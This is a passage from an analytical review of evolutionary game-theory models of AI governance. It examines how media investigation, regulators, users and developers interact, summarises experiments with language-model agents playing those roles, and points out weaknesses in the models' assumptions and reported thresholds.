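The stability results so far come from the replicator equation, which leaves out luck and random switching. Balabanova and colleagues also analysed populations of 100, where both affect the outcome, and gave the four roles to language models. The same 18 people later wrote *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, which uses a simpler model where only users and developers evolve. Because the same people used all these approaches, agreement between them is a check on the reasoning but not independent confirmation.

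### Populations of 100

Members copy one another by the rule given earlier, with β = 0.1. Random switches are so rare that each new strategy either takes over its population or disappears before the next switch occurs. The populations therefore spend nearly all their time in the 16 corner states. The probability of moving from one corner to a neighbouring one is the chance that a single deviant takes over its population, divided by four because the deviant could appear in any of the four populations. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The authors used this chain to calculate the long-run share of time the populations spend in each corner.

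Balabanova and colleagues first assumed that commentators always investigate. In Model I, users then come to follow recommendations, developers build safely and regulators do nothing. Under the takeover formula with c_R = 0.5, the populations spend about 99% of the time in that state. Honest reporting also removes the no-adoption trap, because a user who follows a correct warning loses nothing. Users who follow recommendations can therefore spread by chance among those who refuse AI, after which a developer gains 3.5 by building safely.

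In Model II, honest reports about regulators lead to adoption, safe development and enforcement over a wide range of parameter values. Balabanova and colleagues report one exception, which occurs when enforcement costs 5 and unsafe AI has some value to users. The second condition is doubtful, because at that cost the safe state is unstable whether or not unsafe AI is harmful.

When commentators also respond to incentives, the outcome depends on how much credit they get for a correct recommendation (b_I) and how much blame for a wrong one (c_w). If both are small, investigation collapses and unsafe development increases. Balabanova and colleagues plot this case with c_I = 5, which they consider less realistic but a harder test of honest journalism, and they report very similar findings at 0.5. With c_I = 5, the stability condition puts the turning point at b_I + c_w = 10, and the change there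 is fairly abrupt. At a sum of 11, with all users following, a lone investigator among guessers is about 140 times as likely to take over as a lone guesser among investigators.

Regulators in Model I rarely enforce, and Balabanova and colleagues conclude that there is little need for "hard" regulation when the media can investigate developers. But the values they chose give regulators no reason to enforce, with or without investigation. In the simulations with self-interested media, v is 0 instead of 0.5, so regulators can earn at most 0.5 from enforcement, up from 0.25. Enforcement also costs 0.5, so they can at best break even. Even a break-even strategy sometimes spreads in a small population. According to the takeover formula, regulators facing guessers and followers would enforce about a quarter of the time, and developers would build safely about a fifth of the time.

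The largest difference from the replicator results concerns harmful AI. In the earlier example with ε = −0.1, very large populations stay in whichever state they reach, the safe state or the no-adoption state of Model I. In a population of 100, one user who starts following recommendations has about one chance in 320 of spreading that behaviour to all the others. Commentators then gain 2.5 by investigating, and developers soon gain by building safely. A return to no adoption is so improbable that the populations spend almost all of the long run in the safe state. This result is calculated from the formula; for four evolving populations, Balabanova and colleagues report harmful AI only in their replicator runs. The populations may take a very long time to settle into this pattern, since the method assumes that random switches hardly ever happen.

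### Language models in the four roles

The language-model experiment uses FAIRGAME, a program that turns a payoff table into prompts. Four agents play the commentator, user, developer and regulator. All four run on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Each game lasts one round, and the agents don't communicate or have assigned personalities. Each agent receives a short story about AI governance and a list of the 16 possible outcomes with everyone's payoffs, then replies with only its choice.

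The choices are labelled "Option A" and "Option B" for every role, because a word such as "trust" might influence a model. The drawback is that nothing in the prompt links the options to actions. The story mentions lax regulation before strict, fast development before cautious, and rejecting AI before adopting it, but Option A means strict regulation, cautious development and adopting AI. An agent that matched the options to the story in order would do the opposite of what it intended in three of the four roles. To avoid that, it has to work out what the options mean from 64 numbers, without writing down any reasoning.

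The table below compares the results with the payoff advantages calculated earlier for evenly divided populations, at b_I = 5 and c_I = c_R = 0.5. The advantages are the same for an agent that expects the other three to choose at random.

| Role | Choices in Model I | Choices in Model II | Advantage of the first option against random players (I, II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| commentator | investigates if b_I is high enough | investigates if b_I is high enough | 1.00, 1.00 |
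| user | adopts | adopts, GPT-4o slightly less often at high b_I | 1.60, 1.20 |
| developer | mostly builds safely | builds unsafely more often | 0.59, −0.22 |
| regulator | does not enforce | mostly does not enforce | −0.47, 0.59 |

When b_I was zero, a larger penalty for errors also made commentators investigate more. GPT-4o's commentators investigated more than Mistral's, and in Model II, Mistral's regulators enforced slightly more than GPT-4o's.

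Balabanova and colleagues report two departures from their theory in Model II. Regulators enforce less often than the theory predicts, and developers are unsafe more often. Whether these results depart from the theory depends on the cost of enforcement, c_R. At c_R = 5, the theory also predicts idle regulators and unsafe developers, and an agent facing random players would lose 3.9 by enforcing. The example prompt in the preprint uses c_R = 5, but it is for Model I, and the Model II runs may have used the lower cost.

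The same prompt also casts doubt on Balabanova and colleagues' explanation that users always adopt because ε is 0.2 and adoption always benefits them. In the example, a user who follows a guesser and meets an unsafe developer gets −0.2, which implies that ε is −0.1. The other numbers imply that c_I is 5 and that commentators have no reputational gain or loss, so a commentator gets −5 from one option and 0 from the other whatever anyone else does. The regulator also always does better with Option B, so for these two roles the prompt tests whether a model can find the larger number.

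The agents in this experiment read a table once, never see a result and have nobody to copy, so nothing evolves. Except for the regulators in Model II, their choices lean the way they would if the agents averaged over the table without predicting what the other players will do. The experiment therefore can't confirm that imitation would lead a society to the same outcome, which is what the evolutionary model is about.

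Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the same two language models the earlier game without commentators, and their results differed sharply. When users could make adoption depend on a regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents became more trusting, more willing to enforce and more careful in development. Mistral Large agents moved towards no adoption, unsafe development and no enforcement, even at the low enforcement cost, where the theory favours the safe outcome. Without conditional trust, Mistral's agents preferred adoption, safe development and enforcement even when the enforcement cost was high, although this state cannot last according to the theory.

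Buscemi and colleagues also ran ten-round games, in which agents could react to earlier choices. When GPT-4o played the agents, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so. When Mistral played them, adoption, safe development and enforcement dipped and then recovered. In one-round games with conditional trust, both models mostly still produced no adoption, unsafe development and no enforcement when one agent was given a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user. The researchers hypothesize that the models' choices may reflect both the payoffs and what the models learned in training about real companies and regulators. They warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, much as the choice of participants does in experiments with people.

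GPT-4o and Mistral Large both date from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced them, but newer models do not necessarily match the theory better. In an AI development race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an evolutionary model predicts 99.2% unsafe choices when developers face a low private risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. Agents based on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, never chose the unsafe option at any risk level when the prompt was about technology. When other stories framed the same payoffs, the unsafe share ranged from zero to about a third. Neutral option labels would not remove the story's influence, because the story would still be in the prompt. *Humans Are More Diverse* also cautions that strategy frequencies under selection and choices in response to a prompt are different quantities, so the mismatch does not refute the evolutionary model.

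Other researchers have added selection to their tests. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models wrote strategies for the same game, and selection then acted on a population of 12 agents. A bias towards cooperation persisted. Neither study includes regulators or journalists, but both come closer to testing evolution than asking a model to read a payoff table once.

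### Users who stop checking

The follow-up model drops regulators and treats the media as two fixed sources of information. One is free and no better than a coin toss. The other investigates, is right with probability q, and passes its costs on to its readers. Users can follow either source, adopt everything or adopt nothing. In the plots of behaviour over time, developers earn 0.4 from a sale and pay 0.2 for safety, while the investigating source is right 90% of the time and costs users 0.05 to follow. These values give users the following average payoffs.

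| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| always adopts | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| follows the free source | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| follows the paid source | 0.31 | −0.13 |

Users do best by paying for information when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better to avoid AI, and above it the information costs more than it saves. Developers benefit from being safe only when more than 62.5% of users read the paid source.

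These incentives produce a cycle. As more users read the paid source, developers become safer. Users can then do without the subscription, so more of them adopt AI without checking. Unsafe developers exploit those users until checking is worthwhile again. If the four user strategies are equally common and half the developers are safe at the start, the cycle continues indefinitely. If 45% are safe at the start, the cycle never begins, and users end up never adopting AI while developers never build it safely.

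That bad ending is stable at all realistic values. To see how often it occurs, the researchers tried about 1.17 million starting states, this time with safety and the paid source each costing 0.1. The populations ended there from 38.6% of these states. The average cooperation rate across all starting states, counting adoption by users and safety by developers equally, was 0.54.

The 38.6% figure applies to infinite populations without random switching. In simulations with 100 users, 50 developers and occasional random switches, populations that began with no adoption and no safety consistently left that state and then cycled. The researchers say their simulation results hold only if selection is not too weak and random switching is not too rare. The four-population method, by contrast, assumes that random switching is extremely rare.

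Cooperation breaks down when safety costs developers more than about 0.25 or the paid source costs users more than about 0.35, and the source has to be more accurate as either cost rises. The 0.35 threshold looks too high, because with the user payoffs above, anyone who pays more than 0.21 for information does worse than at least one of the two alternatives, always adopting or never adopting, whatever the share of safe developers. The printed replicator equations also have an extra factor that is valid for two strategies but not four and can push the share of users who always adopt below zero. The finite-population simulations do not rely on those equations and show the same broad pattern, so the cycle is better supported than the exact thresholds.

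The four-population model has no such cycle because it has no users who always adopt. All its adopters follow recommendations, so they can't become less vigilant once products are safe. If users who always adopt entered Model I in its safe state, they would earn 4, the same as followers, and could spread by chance. With b_I = 5 and c_I = 0.5, commentators would stop gaining from investigation once fewer than a sixth of users listened to them.

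The outcome then depends on how much unsafe AI is worth to its users. At ε = 0.2, followers miss out on unsafe products that are still worth having, so users would have no reason to become cautious again and nothing would protect the safe state. If unsafe AI harms its users, followers regain their advantage as soon as unsafe products appear. In the follow-up model, the harm from an unsafe product is twice the benefit of a safe one, so users keep returning to checking.

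Bashir and colleagues found a similar lapse in their model of repeated dealings, where users check developers themselves. When a safe product was worth 4 and the checking cost was low, developers became fully safe, even though the fine in those runs was only a fifth of the cost of safety. At a checking cost of 0.5, users alternated between relaxing and tightening their checks. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users stopped using AI.

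Users who learned by trial and error instead of imitation did better. A few of them kept checking at a cost of 1, which was enough to deter developers from acting unsafely. When agents experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2. This fits the simulations of the follow-up model, in which random switching moved populations out of the bad outcome.

### Mistakes, bias and easy praise

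The four-population model assumes that investigators never make mistakes. This matters little at the standard values, because a sale is worth much more to a developer than the cost of building safely. If all users follow commentators who are right with probability q, a developer in Model I gains 4(2q − 1) − 0.5 by building safely, which is positive for any q above 56.25%.

The treatment of guessing is a more serious problem. The model's guessers are wrong half the time even when every product is safe. A real journalist who noticed that AI products were generally safe could recommend all of them, be right every time and avoid the cost of investigating. In the safe state of Model I, such a commentator would earn b_I, while an investigator earns b_I − c_I. Uncritical praise would therefore spread, and developers could sell unsafe products again.

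Journalists do better by investigating than by praising only while the share of unsafe products is greater than c_I/(b_I + c_w). At the lower investigation cost, this threshold is one product in twelve if b_I is 5 and one in four if b_I is 1. Below the threshold, journalists would become less vigilant for the same reason as the users in the follow-up model, and the safe state would no longer be stable.

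The follow-up model has the same fair coin toss, but the paper proposes a remedy. Each outlet would start with a fixed opinion of all developers, anywhere from complete trust to complete distrust, and would revise its opinion of a developer only if its investigation uncovered the truth. How often this happened would depend on how much the outlet spent. Such a model could include both uncritical journalists and permanent critics whose warnings keep people away from safe products. The paper also notes that biased media may be more profitable, in which case selection could favour bias over accuracy.

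They also acknowledge that real users hear from many, often contradictory, sources at once, and that researchers would first have to decide how users combine them. They think it would take a substantially different model to cover harm to people who do not use the product, such as copyright violations, biased decisions about minorities or political polarisation. Users in all these models reward a developer for what the product does for them, so however good the journalism was, a product that serves its buyers well and harms everyone else would keep selling.

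*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the media wider influence but no incentives. It simulates six AI companies, their customers, a regulator, several kinds of funder, an organisation that runs benchmarks and one media outlet. Language models make the monthly decisions of the companies, funders and regulator, while fixed rules govern the market and the media.

The outlet always reports critical incidents and chooses up to six other events to cover each month. Bad coverage makes a company's customers more likely to look elsewhere and its funders less generous, and it also reaches the regulator. In one run, a critical incident reduced the market leader's share by 36 percentage points in a single month. But the outlet pays nothing for its information and has no reputation to protect, so the simulation can't show when journalists would choose to investigate.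 Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and outline experiments on media coverage without running them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.
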